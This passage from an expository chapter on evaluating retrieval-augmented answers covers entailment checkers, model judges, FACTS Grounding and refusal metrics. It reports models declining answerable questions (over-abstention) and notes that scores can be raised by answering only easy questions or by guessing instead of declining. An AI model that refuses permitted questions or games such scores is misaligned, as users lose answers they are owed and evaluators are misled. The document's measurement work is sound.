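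The list also reflects an assessor's view of what anyone asking the question should learn. The best system in the 2025 evaluation included only 39% of the facts that assessors considered vital. But someone who wanted just one of those facts, and found it in the opening sentence, might have been satisfied.

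## Entailment checks and model judges

Developers who change a prompt or a retriever every week can't wait for annotators to reread the sources each time, so they rely on automatic checkers for routine testing. Some checkers are small models trained to recognise entailment. Others, called model judges, are general language models prompted to grade answers. Both kinds regularly make errors, which can move a published score by several points.

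### From two texts to three probabilities

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or is neutral, meaning it does neither. To check an answer, we use the source as the premise and a claim from the answer as the hypothesis. For example, the shop's sentence "Opened items may be exchanged for the same model" entails "Opened headphones can be exchanged", contradicts "Opened items can never be exchanged", and is neutral about "The shop sells gift cards".

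An NLI model reads the two texts together and computes a raw score z for each of the three relations. A standard function, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(entailment) = exp(z₁) ÷ [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)]

The other two probabilities have the same denominator. For example, raw scores of 4.0 for entailment, 0.5 for contradiction and 1.0 for neutral give probabilities of about 0.93, 0.03 and 0.05.

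Models learn to judge entailment from large collections of sentence pairs labelled by crowdworkers. In most of these pairs the premise is a single sentence, so a model trained on them is poorly prepared for a premise several pages long. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, illustrated the problem with a four-sentence document and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence had no support in the document. An NLI model put the probability of entailment at 0.91 when it was given both texts whole, but found no support for the last sentence when the texts were compared sentence by sentence.

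### Building the full check

A complete check of an answer has six steps:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, replacing words such as "it" and "this" with what they refer to.
3. Select the passages that might support each claim.
4. Have the NLI model score every pair of passage and claim.
5. For each claim, keep the highest entailment probability, since one supporting passage is enough.
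6. Average these values over all the claims.

Laban and colleagues' simpler method uses whole sentences as claims without rewriting them, but the last three steps are the same. In their example, the best matches for the three summary sentences scored 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, for an average of 0.67. Without the unsupported sentence, the summary would have scored 0.985.

The table below applies the full check to the four headphones answers. The scores are illustrative and don't come from a real model.

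| Answer | Claim after rewriting | Entailed by the returns sentence | Entailed by the exchange sentence | Highest | Answer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | Unopened items may be returned within 30 days | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Invented | Opened headphones can be refunded within 30 days | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| | A refund requires the original packaging | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | |
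| Refusal | The policy does not cover refunds on opened headphones | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Exchange | Opened headphones cannot be refunded | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| | Opened headphones can be exchanged for the same model | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 | |

The check catches the invented answer only because of the rewriting. The original wording, "you can have a refund within 30 days", doesn't mention that the box is open. An NLI model might score that wording 0.60 against the returns sentence, which would raise the answer's score from 0.03 to about 0.31.

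The refusal scores badly because no single sentence of the policy can show what the whole policy leaves out. The cautious version of the exchange answer would score lower for the same reason, since it says that the policy does not mention a refund. Checkers, like annotators, need a separate rule for statements about what a document omits.

### From SummaC to prompted judges

Most early checkers were built for news summaries. Laban and colleagues cite an earlier test in which an off-the-shelf NLI model, given whole documents, judged summaries with 52% accuracy, barely better than chance. The best version of their own checker, SummaC, reached 74.4% on six sets of human-labelled summaries. Instead of taking the highest score for each summary sentence, it uses a small trained layer to combine the distribution of all the sentence's scores, which reduces the effect of a single extreme score. Researchers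 still use SummaC, for instance to measure how fine-tuning changes a model's faithfulness.

The 74.4% is a balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of supported texts that the checker accepts, and specificity is the share of unsupported texts that it rejects. A checker that accepted every text would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%, so its balanced accuracy would be 50% no matter how few of the texts were unsupported.

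*TRUE* (2022) widened the comparison to 12 measures and 11 datasets, including conversations and fact-checking as well as summaries. It reports AUC, the chance (here as a percentage) that a measure ranks a randomly chosen consistent text above a randomly chosen inconsistent one. An NLI model with 11 billion parameters averaged 81.5, and a smaller one 76.8. Another method, which generates questions from the answer, has a model answer them from the source, and compares the two sets of answers, averaged 80.7. Averaging the scores from the larger NLI model, the question-based method and a version of SummaC raised the result to 86.0, so the methods made partly different mistakes. Simple word overlap averaged 63.8.

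By 2024, the text to be checked came from much better language models. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a small checker trained on deliberately difficult examples. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that supported the fact only when combined. It then wrote a document that included all of these sentences. Removing one sentence produced a nearly identical document that no longer supported the claim. On ten datasets, most of them consisting of text from recent models, the 770-million-parameter checker had an average balanced accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking all 13,000 claims in the test set cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

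SummaC's trained version scored 62.1% on the same test. The drop from 74.4% is partly because Laban and colleagues had tuned the pass mark separately for each dataset, while the MiniCheck test used one fixed mark. Still, a checker's accuracy on one kind of text doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on another.

A model judge needs no special training. The developer writes a prompt that contains the source, the claim and a definition of each label, and the model replies with a label and often a reason. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 242 examples from Microsoft's New Bing, using three labels that correspond to entailment, neutral and contradiction. GPT-4 chose the right label about 85% of the time, but it did much worse on contradictions, which it usually labeled as supported. The examples may also have been easier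 for GPT-4 to judge than for another model, since New Bing itself ran on GPT-4. Prompt wording greatly affected weaker models. ChatGPT's accuracy on the same examples ranged from 45% to 62% across four prompts.

Specialised checkers kept up with general-purpose models for a while. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, which extends the MiniCheck test to 11 datasets, ranked a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck above Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 when those models were new.

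### How closely recent judges match people

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, asked whether that ranking depended on mistakes in the human labels. They collected 1,749 claims from 14 benchmarks and had four language models check them. When a model disagreed with the human label, three model judges examined its reasoning. If all three approved the reasoning, two of the researchers reviewed the case. They found that 6.7% of the claims were mislabeled and another 9.1% were ambiguous.

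Fixing the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous claims raised every checker's macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. The language models gained most. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 76.0 to 86.0 and OpenAI's o1 from 72.7 to 85.4. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck rose from 73.4 to 81.2 but dropped from second place to fifth out of nine.

The corrected scores are probably somewhat too high for language models. Seo and colleagues reviewed a label only if a model had disputed it, so any wrong label that all four models agreed with stayed in the test. They left those four models out of the ranking, but other language models are likely to share some of their mistakes. *TRUE* supports the main point with an older set of checkers. The human label was wrong in 35 of the 80 cases examined where the three best measures all disagreed with it, compared with 10 of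 100 randomly sampled cases.

Examples may help a judge more reliably than longer instructions. Seo and colleagues added nine worked examples to the prompt, and 11 of the 12 language models improved. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) also reports a substantial improvement from showing a judge errors that people had marked in other answers. Researchers can also adjust the prompt until the judge agrees with human labels, as the FACTS Grounding team did by comparing several prompts. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) used 540 hand-labelled cases to revise the prompt and kept another 108 for a final test. The separate test cases matter because a prompt can be fitted to the quirks of the cases used to write it.

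Agreement with human raters can be a weak measure of a checker when the raters accept most claims. For *EJAI* (2026), a system that answers questions about the environmental effects of data centres, four researchers working in pairs labelled 185 claims. GPT-4o agreed with them 90.0% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 85.1%, and the researchers agreed with one another 88.6%. The researchers rejected only 9.5% of claims, so a checker that accepted everything would have agreed with about 90.5% of their labels. GPT-4o rejected 3.8% and GPT-6 Astra 13.5%. GPT-6 Astra's lower agreement may simply reflect a stricter reading, and it could well be the more useful of the two for finding bad claims.

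As in the TREC evaluation, averages can match while individual ratings differ. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes an assistant that answers students' questions about university policies, a setting close to the shop's. On a scale from 0 to 2, human raters gave its answers an average of 1.63 for groundedness and GPT-5.4 gave 1.67, but the kappa between them was only 0.40. GPT-5.4 was more lenient on correctness, with an average of 1.44 against the human raters' 1.24, and kappa fell to 0.14.

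Two strong judges can also disagree. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, used GPT-5.1 to score the faithfulness of hundreds of system designs, then had Claude Opus 4.7 rescore 220 examples with the same instructions. The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.44 and a kappa of 0.35. When the researchers tried Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the absolute scores changed but the ranking of their four main designs did not. A faithfulness score of 0.90 from one judge therefore can't be compared with 0.90 from another, even on the same task.

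Long research reports are harder to check. *DeepFact* (2026) reports 83.4% accuracy for a new claim checker on such reports, 24.9 points better than traditional fact-checkers. Human experts reached 90.9% accuracy only after repeatedly auditing and revising the labels, and they were better at auditing than at labelling claims from scratch.

### Automatic measures of short answers

Most of these tests cover summaries or mixed collections of claims. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* tested automatic measures on question answering itself, using answers from four models from 2022 and 2023. Graduate students judged 1,200 answers for correctness, meaning they were accurate and gave the user what they asked for, and another 544 for faithfulness to a relevant passage. The researchers then compared each automatic measure with these judgements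 using a rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Property | Measure | How it works | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Exact match | Answer is identical to a reference answer | 0.27 |
| | F1 | Words shared with the reference, with a penalty for extra words | 0.47 |
| | Recall | Share of the reference's words found in the answer | 0.60 |
| | GPT-4 judge | Prompted with the question, reference and answer | 0.67 |
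| Faithfulness | GPT-3.5 judge | Prompted with the passage and answer | 0.24 |
| | Q² | Generates questions from the answer and compares replies using NLI | 0.29 |
| | K-Precision | Share of the answer's words found in the passage | 0.50 |
| | GPT-4 judge | Prompted with the passage and answer | 0.55 |

The older correctness measures failed because they gave low scores to correct answers written as full sentences. For a question about where the composer of the musical *Big Fish* was a resident artist, the reference answer was "Ars Nova Theater". A model's answer that also named the composer and the city was correct but got a low F1 score. Exact match accepted only 22% of the answers that people considered correct. Recall does better because it ignores extra words, but for the same reason it may give a sentence and its negation the same score.

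Faithfulness was harder to measure. Even GPT-4's correlation was moderate, and K-Precision, which counts shared words, beat every other measure except GPT-4. That ranking is partly due to the answers tested. People found 85.3% of them fully supported, and many of the worst failures were short inventions with no words in common with the passage, such as the reply "1835" to a question about when pencils stopped containing lead (they never contained any). K-Precision catches those easily, but it is less likely to catch an answer that gave a dragonfly's cruising speed as 10 to 15 miles per hour when the passage gave about 9.9, because most of the other words match.

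The researchers used Recall and K-Precision to compare models on a larger scale, and concluded that correctness and faithfulness trade off. On a set of real Google queries, the older model Flan-T5 had a K-Precision of 94.0% and a Recall of 54.0%, while GPT-3.5 had 65.5% and 58.0%. This is weaker evidence of a conflict than it appears, because Flan-T5 tended to answer in a few words, often taken from the passage, while GPT-3.5 wrote sentences. K-Precision counts every word that isn't in the passage against an answer, including harmless connecting words, so GPT-3.5's score doesn't mean that a third of what it wrote lacked support.

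Their test of abstention is more convincing because it does not rely on a measure of wording. They told each model to reply "I don't know" if the passage did not contain the answer. On the Google queries, GPT-3.5 declined 98.4% of the time when given an irrelevant passage. But the instruction also suppressed answers that the passage supported. When the passage did contain the answer, GPT-3.5 still declined 47.4% of the time and Llama-2 57.8%.

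### Where checkers go wrong

Taking the highest score over separate sentences fails when the evidence is spread out. For instance, the rule that verified new users can extend their free trial follows from three sentences of the subscription policy together, and none would score well alone. Larger passages help if the checker can combine facts within them. *MiniCheck* describes an interview in which one speaker says that airlines blame weather and labour disputes, and a second replies that weather is a fair excuse but labour is not. A summary wrongly stated that experts disagree with the airlines about both. To catch the error, a checker has to connect the two speakers' statements and treat the two excuses separately. Seo and colleagues found that small checkers still fell well behind large models on claims that need several steps of reasoning, though training on artificial examples of such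 claims narrowed the gap.

Claims that the text only implies cause a different problem, because people disagree about them too. One of Seo and colleagues' ambiguous claims called a football team the Red Devils, while the article called it United. A model that links the nickname to Manchester United accepts the claim, but an annotator who doesn't know the nickname may reject it. Missing or indirect context accounted for 38% of the ambiguous claims, vague or double meanings for 30%, and outside knowledge for 20%. The "no refund" claim about the headphones would also count as ambiguous. A checker's verdict on it depends on which convention for implied claims its training labels or prompt follow, and developers can at least state that convention in the prompt.

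Long sources also reduced accuracy, at least for older checkers. Laban and colleagues found that NLI models failed on documents of 50 sentences or more, which is why they compared single sentences. In *TRUE*, all three leading measures got worse once the source was longer than about 200 words, although two of them still had an AUC above 82.5 for sources longer than 500 words. Today's judges can read far longer texts, so these limits are out of date. Splitting a long document is still risky because the step that selects passages may miss the one that supports the claim, and the checker then wrongly reports the answer as unfaithful.

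Claim splitting can go wrong before any scoring starts. A claim such as "This is not considered overpopulation" can't be checked because "this" is undefined. Seo and colleagues filtered out about 42% of the examples they first collected because the claim was ambiguous or uncheckable when read alone. Yet *MiniCheck* found little benefit from the usual remedies. Splitting sentences into smaller facts raised GPT-4's accuracy by 0.3 points, lowered the MiniCheck model's by 1.4, and made checking two to four times as expensive. Rewriting sentences to stand alone made no difference to GPT-4. In those datasets the source and the sentence usually shared a topic, so the checkers could infer what a pronoun meant. A wrong inference would matter in the invented headphones answer.

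Averaging scores over separate claims can also hide a serious error. If an answer makes nine trivial correct claims and one dangerous false one, it scores 0.9, and padding it with ten more trivial correct claims would raise the score to 0.95. In an example from *TRUE*, the source said that police had questioned a French politician and his wife over claims that she was paid for fake work. The generated text said they were questioned over claims that she "worked illegally". Everything else was right, so the question-based measure gave the text a high score. Taking the lowest claim score instead of the average would catch such cases, but it would also reject more good answers.

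Most checkers score a claim too highly when its wording resembles the source, and word overlap is the most extreme case. One set of sentence pairs in *TRUE* consists of near-copies with words swapped. In one pair, Tommy Lee produced some tracks and Michael Beinhorn played drums in the first sentence, and the roles are reversed in the second. On this set, word overlap had an AUC of 51.1, about chance, against 86.4 for the NLI model. Language models make this mistake less often, but Yue and colleagues found that nearly a third of GPT-4's errors came from missing fine details. It passed a claim about a treatment for indigestion "in the early 1800s" although the source didn't give that date. It also accepted an average salary of $131,930 when the source had $132,147, on the grounds that the figures were very close.

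### Unsupported or merely uncontradicted

Two checkers can process the same claims without error and still report different scores if they treat neutral claims differently. A claim is neutral if the source neither entails nor contradicts it. MiniCheck counts both neutral and contradicted claims as unsupported. A checker could instead count only contradicted claims as errors.

Bal and Puhan (2026), in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, show the effect of the second rule. They tested GPT-4o-mini on 250 biomedical questions with five retrieval methods and scored the answers with DeepEval, a widely available evaluation tool. Faithfulness was between 0.893 and 0.902 for all five methods. When they asked the same questions without documents, so that the model could answer only from memory, faithfulness rose to 0.978.

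Answers generated without documents had the best faithfulness score because the tool counted only claims that contradicted the supplied documents, and these answers had no documents to contradict. Under an entailment rule, the same answers would score close to zero, since an empty source supports no claims about medicine. Bal and Puhan identify the result as an artefact, but earlier in the paper they define the measure as whether the documents support every claim. A reader who relied on that definition would also misread the other five scores, which show that the answers rarely contradicted their documents but not how much the model added from memory.

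The packaging rule in the invented headphones answer would pass a contradiction check, because the policy does not mention packaging. In RAGTruth, baseless additions far outnumbered conflicts, so a measure that ignores baseless additions misses most of the errors people find in answers to questions.

### Correcting for a checker's errors

If we know how often a checker accepts unsupported claims and how often it rejects supported ones, we can estimate the true share of supported claims from the share it accepts. Epidemiologists do the same when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

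Let t be the true share of supported claims. The checker accepts two groups. The first is the supported claims it gets right, which make up t × sensitivity of the total. The second is the unsupported claims it wrongly accepts, which make up (1 − t) × (1 − specificity). The observed rate is the sum of the two:

observed rate = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for t gives the correction:

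true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a checker with 95% sensitivity and 75% specificity accepts 880 of an assistant's 1,000 claims. The true share of supported claims is (0.88 + 0.75 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.63 ÷ 0.70, or 90%. At that rate, the checker would accept 855 of the 900 supported claims and 25 of the 100 unsupported ones, which adds up to 880.

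The observed and true rates differ by only two points, but the individual verdicts are much less reliable. The checker rejects 120 claims, of which 75 are unsupported and 45 are supported. A product that automatically deleted every rejected claim would lose those 45 supported claims and still show its users 25 unsupported ones.

If a checker has the same error rates for two systems, the measured gap between them is the real gap multiplied by the denominator. In this example the denominator is 0.70, so a real gap of 10 points appears as 7. For a checker with MiniCheck's average balanced accuracy of 74.7%, sensitivity and specificity add up to 1.494, so the denominator is 0.494 and the same gap appears as about 5 points. A small difference on a leaderboard may therefore reflect a larger real one. If the checker's error rates differ between the systems, for example because of their writing styles,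 a single correction won't work.

The correction is accurate only if the error rates used in it are accurate. If a team measured the 95% sensitivity on 200 supported claims, the sampling uncertainty is about three points either way. A sensitivity of 92% would put the true share of supported claims at 94%, and one of 98% would put it at 86%, so the share of unsupported claims could be anywhere from 6% to 14%. With a sensitivity of 87%, the formula gives more than 100%, a sign that the error rates don't fit the claims being checked.

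Specificity is often harder to estimate, because good systems make few unsupported claims. A typical rater would reject only about 18 of the 185 claims in the *EJAI* sample, which is too few to tell whether a judge catches half of such claims or three-quarters. Teams that want a usable correction need to label extra unsupported claims, and to take them from the system they are testing, because made-up errors tend to be easier to spot.

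### Why entailment can't measure helpfulness

An entailment check takes only a source and a claim as input, so its result, like the citation scores, does not depend on what the asker needs. Some model judges also receive the question, but mainly to help interpret the answer. Yue and colleagues include the question in their prompt but state that their check does not measure whether the answer responds to it.

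The average over claims also measures only what the answer contains. If a patient asks about a drug's side effects and the leaflet lists six, an answer that gives only the mildest one gets a perfect score. To detect that the other five are missing, an evaluator needs a list of what a good answer should include, such as the nuggets that TREC's assessors write. Checking how much of the source appears in the answer wouldn't solve the problem, because most of a long document is irrelevant to any one question and the check would reward answers for including all of it.

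A developer can have a judge score relevance separately, which detects some failures that faithfulness scores miss. In Bal and Puhan's study, the answers written without documents scored 0.287 for relevance, while the others scored 0.658 to 0.701. But relevance is only one part of helpfulness, and the invented headphones answer would score well on relevance too.

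## Benchmarks that score support and usefulness together

The easiest way to get a high faithfulness score is to assert very little. Suppose a user gives a model a company's annual report and asks for the main reasons revenue fell in the third quarter. The model replies, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The report supports this answer, so it would get full marks on an entailment check, but the user still doesn't know why revenue fell. A developer who compared models on faithfulness alone would tend to choose the vaguest one. Some benchmarks therefore also test whether an answer addresses the request, and their designers have to decide how to combine the two results.

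### FACTS Grounding

Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, use the revenue example to explain the design of their benchmark, FACTS Grounding. They published 860 of its 1,719 prompts and kept the other 859 private so that developers couldn't tune models to them. Each prompt consists of a document, a request, and an instruction to answer only from the document. The documents come from fields such as finance, medicine and law, and average about 2,500 tokens (words or parts of words), with a maximum of 32,000. One prompt pairs a document on window-cleaning robots with a request to explain how the robots work and what they mean for the people who do the job now. Jacovi and colleagues left out requests that call for creativity, expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning, so a good answer mostly depends on finding and organising information in the document.

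Three model judges (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) first decide whether a response adequately addresses the request. If all three decide that it doesn't, the response fails, however well the document supports it. Each judge also checks whether the document supports every claim that needs support, and fails the response if any claim is unsupported. A model's final score is the share of its responses that pass, averaged over the three judges. Jacovi and colleagues used judges from three companies because models tend to favour their own writing. In their results, a judge scored its own responses about 3% higher on average.

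They report that disqualification lowers scores by 1% to 5%. The averages they print for each model fall by 0.4 to 2.9 points. Gemini 1.5 Flash led Gemini 2.0 Flash by 85.8 to 85.6 on grounding alone, but Gemini 2.0 Flash took the lead by 83.6 to 82.9 after disqualification. Both gaps are well within each score's margin of error of nearly two points, so the change of order is weak evidence that Gemini 2.0 Flash gives more useful answers.

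### What the judges miss

Jacovi and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with human labels on both tasks. The judges' macro-F1 was 70 to 71 for grounding and 55 to 61 for deciding whether a response addressed the request. The second test had 450 responses, and the published error rates imply that people had labelled a third of them inadequate. The three judges were right 67% to 70% of the time on this test, while a judge that passed every response would have been right 67% of the time.

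Most of their errors were inadequate responses that they let through. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 63% of these, Gemini 1.5 Pro 74% and GPT-4o 81%. (The paper doesn't label the error rates by class. But if they referred to adequate responses, the three judges together would disqualify at least a sixth of all good answers, which doesn't fit a fall in scores of 5% at most.)

Requiring all three judges to agree makes the filter even weaker. It can't catch more inadequate responses than GPT-4o alone, which caught 29 out of 150, or 19%, but it wrongly disqualifies at most 5% of adequate ones. Jacovi and colleagues chose this rule because they wanted the benchmark to measure mainly grounding and to remove only the worst responses. The small fall in scores is therefore weak evidence of how often models give inadequate responses. If the responses on the leaderboard resemble those in the test, the filter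 keeps at least four in five inadequate responses and disqualifies some adequate ones. A high score is reasonable evidence that a model keeps to its document, but much weaker evidence that its answers are useful.

The judges also don't see the document when they assess whether a response is adequate. When Jacovi and colleagues included it, all three judges accepted more responses and missed 74% to 92% of the inadequate ones. But without the document, a judge can't detect what a response has left out.

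The benchmark could pass the useless answer about the headphones and fail the useful one. The copied answer ("Unopened items may be returned within 30 days") could well pass both tests, since it looks like a reply to a question about refunds and repeats the policy word for word. The exchange answer might fail because the policy never explicitly rules out a refund, and under the grounding prompt that worked best for Gemini and GPT-4o, the judge must treat a sentence as unsupported unless the evidence is indisputable.

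The grounding judges also made many errors. Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 56% of the responses that people had labelled as not fully grounded, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 45% and GPT-4o accepted 32%. Correcting for the judges' errors would change these scores considerably.

### The second version

Google DeepMind (2025) released a second version in December 2025, as part of a set with three other tests. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, kept the prompts and the two-part scoring but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and revised the grounding prompt. The new judges had a macro-F1 of about 65 on a separate set of 320 labelled responses. This set seems to have been harder, since the old judges scored only 53 to 60 on it, compared with 70 to 71 on a different set. Gemini 2.5 Flash still classified about half of the ungrounded responses as grounded, and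 GPT-5 about a third.

| Model | Grounding score, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 |
| o3 | 36.2 |

These models are now at least a year old, and the newer ones among them did not reliably score higher. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average across Cheng and colleagues' four tests, but on grounding it scored five points below Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5. Since the published figure combines both parts of the scoring, it doesn't show whether GPT-5.1 lost those points by adding unsupported claims or by failing to address requests.

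The top score fell from 83.6 in the first version to 74.2, but the judges have changed, so the drop doesn't mean that models got worse. The two companies that supplied the new judges also took the first four places. Favouritism of the size measured in the first version, about 3%, could affect the order of close scores but probably doesn't explain the seven-point gap between fourth and fifth place.

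### Refusals and coverage

Every request in FACTS Grounding can be answered from its document, so a model can only lose points by declining. In real use, some questions have no answer in the documents, and a system should decline them. But if refusals don't count against a system, developers can also raise its score by having it answer only the easiest questions, which it will rarely get wrong.

A coverage curve shows this by plotting the quality of the attempted answers against the share of questions attempted. Menick and colleagues drew such curves for GopherCite in 2022. For each question, the system generated many candidate answers, up to 64 for short factual questions, and a reward model picked the best one. If that candidate scored below a threshold, the system replied "I don't know", so raising the threshold lowers coverage.

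GopherCite's curves rose as coverage fell. Declining about a third of the questions raised the share of good answers from 80% to 90% for short questions and from 67% to 80% for longer ones. If the reward model's scores were unrelated to answer quality, the curves would have been flat, because removing questions at random leaves the share of good answers unchanged. Menick and colleagues also tried declining questions when the language model gave its own answer a low probability, but this worked less well than using the reward model's score.

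The curves come from only 115 short questions and 121 longer ones, so even the full-coverage figures have a margin of error of six or seven points. Menick and colleagues note that 90% is higher than the 83.5% for human-written reference answers, but this comparison favours GopherCite because the human answers covered every question. People might also have done better if they could have skipped the hardest third.

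A curve can also rise without the answers becoming truer, because raters accepted some false answers as supported, such as the one about Red Bull. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, the underlying model without documents gave truthful answers 31.0% of the time and informative ones 82.2% of the time, compared with 22.4% and 96.9% for GopherCite. Finding something to quote made GopherCite answer more often, and often wrongly. Menick and colleagues also warn that a system can quote evidence that supports its answer and ignore evidence against it, such as failed attempts to replicate a study. Declining to give answers that the reward model scores low may not remove such errors, because that model learned from the ratings of people who saw only the quotation.

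### Two systems that change places

The web-search test in the 2025 FACTS set shows how much the scoring of refusals affects results. It has 1,884 questions with known answers, and every model uses the same search engine. Cheng and colleagues report how often each model answered correctly and how often it declined to answer. The table converts their figures for two models into counts per 1,000 questions.

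| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, as a share of all questions | Right, as a share of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 753 | 193 | 54 | 75% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 732 | 99 | 169 | 73% | 88% |

Grok 4 ranks above Claude 4.5 Opus if refusals count as failures, but below it if refusals are left out. Both ways of counting can mislead. Leaving refusals out rewards a system for avoiding difficult questions. Counting them as failures makes a refusal as bad as a false answer, so guessing instead of refusing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Cheng and colleagues make this point about another of their tests, where guessing is the best strategy for plain accuracy.

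A more useful comparison gives a wrong answer an explicit cost. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −k. The two models tie when

753 − 193k = 732 − 99k

which gives k = 21 ÷ 94, or about 0.22. Claude 4.5 Opus is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good. That is surely true of medical or legal questions, and probably of most others. Someone using the system for a pub quiz might prefer Grok 4, which gives 21 more right answers at the price of 94 more wrong ones.

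These figures are based on comparing answers with a reference, so they measure correctness rather than faithfulness to the web pages. A correct answer from the model's memory counts as much as one from the search results.

### Justified and needless refusals

Neither way of counting depends on whether the system was right to decline. To judge that, an evaluator has to know whether the documents contain the answer to each question.

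Trust-Score, from *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG* (2024), uses this information. It is the average of three parts:

- The refusal part averages two F1 scores, one for declining the questions that the documents can't answer and one for attempting those that they can.
- The correctness part compares answers with reference facts, but counts only the facts that the documents contain, so a model gains nothing by recalling the others from memory.
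- The citation part is the citation F1 described earlier, with an NLI model in place of human annotators.

A system that declines every question scores zero on correctness and citations, and one that answers every question loses points on refusal. But the final average doesn't show which of the three parts is weak.

Filice, Haramaty and colleagues (2025), in *Generate but Verify*, instead have the system produce two outputs for every question: an answer, and a prediction of whether the retrieved passages support that answer. A product would show the answer only if the prediction is yes. They call the task "answering with faithfulness" and score it with two measures:

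Precision = approved answers that are faithful ÷ all approved answers

Recall = approved answers that are faithful ÷ questions that the passages can answer

In an example set of 100 questions, the passages can answer 80. The model writes a faithful answer to 64 of these. The predictor approves 60 answers, of which 54 are faithful. Precision is 54 ÷ 60, or 90%, and recall is 54 ÷ 80, or 67.5%. Users see six unfaithful answers, and the system withholds ten faithful ones.

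Recall can be split into two factors, which shows where the useful answers were lost:

54 ÷ 80 = (54 ÷ 64) × (64 ÷ 80)

The first factor, 84%, is how often the predictor recognises faithful answers, and the second, 80%, is how often the model writes them. If the second factor were low, a more lenient threshold wouldn't help much, and the developer would need a better answering model.

Filice and colleagues tested several methods with models of 3 to 72 billion parameters on three sets of short factual questions. Checking a finished answer against the passages worked better than asking beforehand whether the passages contained an answer. The simplest method was to tell the model to reply "DONT KNOW" if the answer wasn't there. With a small Llama model, this method had an average F1 of 29, against 59 for the best method. With the largest model, Qwen 2.5 72B, it reached 72, less than a point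 below the best method. But the instruction gives a developer only one combination of precision and recall. A score with an adjustable threshold gives a range of combinations, so a medical service can choose high precision and accept more refusals.

They also tested letting the system answer from memory instead of refusing. On a set of biomedical questions, half of which couldn't be answered from the passages, this raised accuracy by about 10% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 8% for Qwen, but by at most 3% for the smaller models. The two aims conflict here because the user gets more correct answers, but some have no source that anyone can check. A product could reduce the problem by labelling those answers as coming from memory.

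Whether a benchmark takes the model's memory into account also affects which refusals count as justified. *ERA* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2026) treats a question as answerable if the passages contain the answer or the model usually gets it right without them. A model that declines because the passages are irrelevant may therefore lose points under ERA's measure but gain them under Trust-Score. ERA's definition suits a general assistant, but a shop answering questions about its own policy needs the stricter definition, which considers only the passages.

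All these measures work best for short questions with one correct answer. Filice and colleagues left out longer answers because the documents may support only part of a long answer, so a single yes or no can't describe whether it is supported.

### The same question with and without the deciding fact

Tests of refusal usually compare questions that have answers with questions that don't. The two sets may differ in topic or wording, so a model could learn to decline a certain style of question regardless of what the document contains. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, avoid this problem by asking each question twice, once with a passage that contains the deciding fact and once with a nearly identical passage that doesn't. In the headphones example, we could ask whether opened items can be exchanged, first with the whole policy and then with the exchange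 sentence deleted. A faithful system should say yes the first time and decline to answer the second time.

Their benchmark, PFaithBench, has 3,344 such pairs, adapted from existing question sets. For questions that need several facts, they replaced one of the necessary passages with an irrelevant one. For the other questions, a language model rewrote the passage to remove the answer, and two postgraduate students checked each result. The students rejected more than a fifth of the rewrites, which suggests that benchmarks built this way without human checks contain many faulty examples.

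Zhang and colleagues define over-answering as answering when the fact is missing, and over-abstention as declining when it is present. Their strict score counts a pair of cases, one with the fact and one without, only if the model answers the first correctly and declines to answer the second.

They tested 39 open-weight models, counting reasoning modes as separate models, and told each to reply "I don't know" if the passage was insufficient. They report that 35 of the 39 leaned towards over-answering, though the averages they print give 34. Qwen3.6-27B in reasoning mode was the most accurate when the passage contained the deciding fact, getting 81% of those questions right. But it also answered 57% of the questions whose deciding fact was missing, and its strict score was only 34%. Qwen3.5-9B in reasoning mode would have ranked below it on an ordinary accuracy test, with 78%, but had the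 best strict score, 64%.

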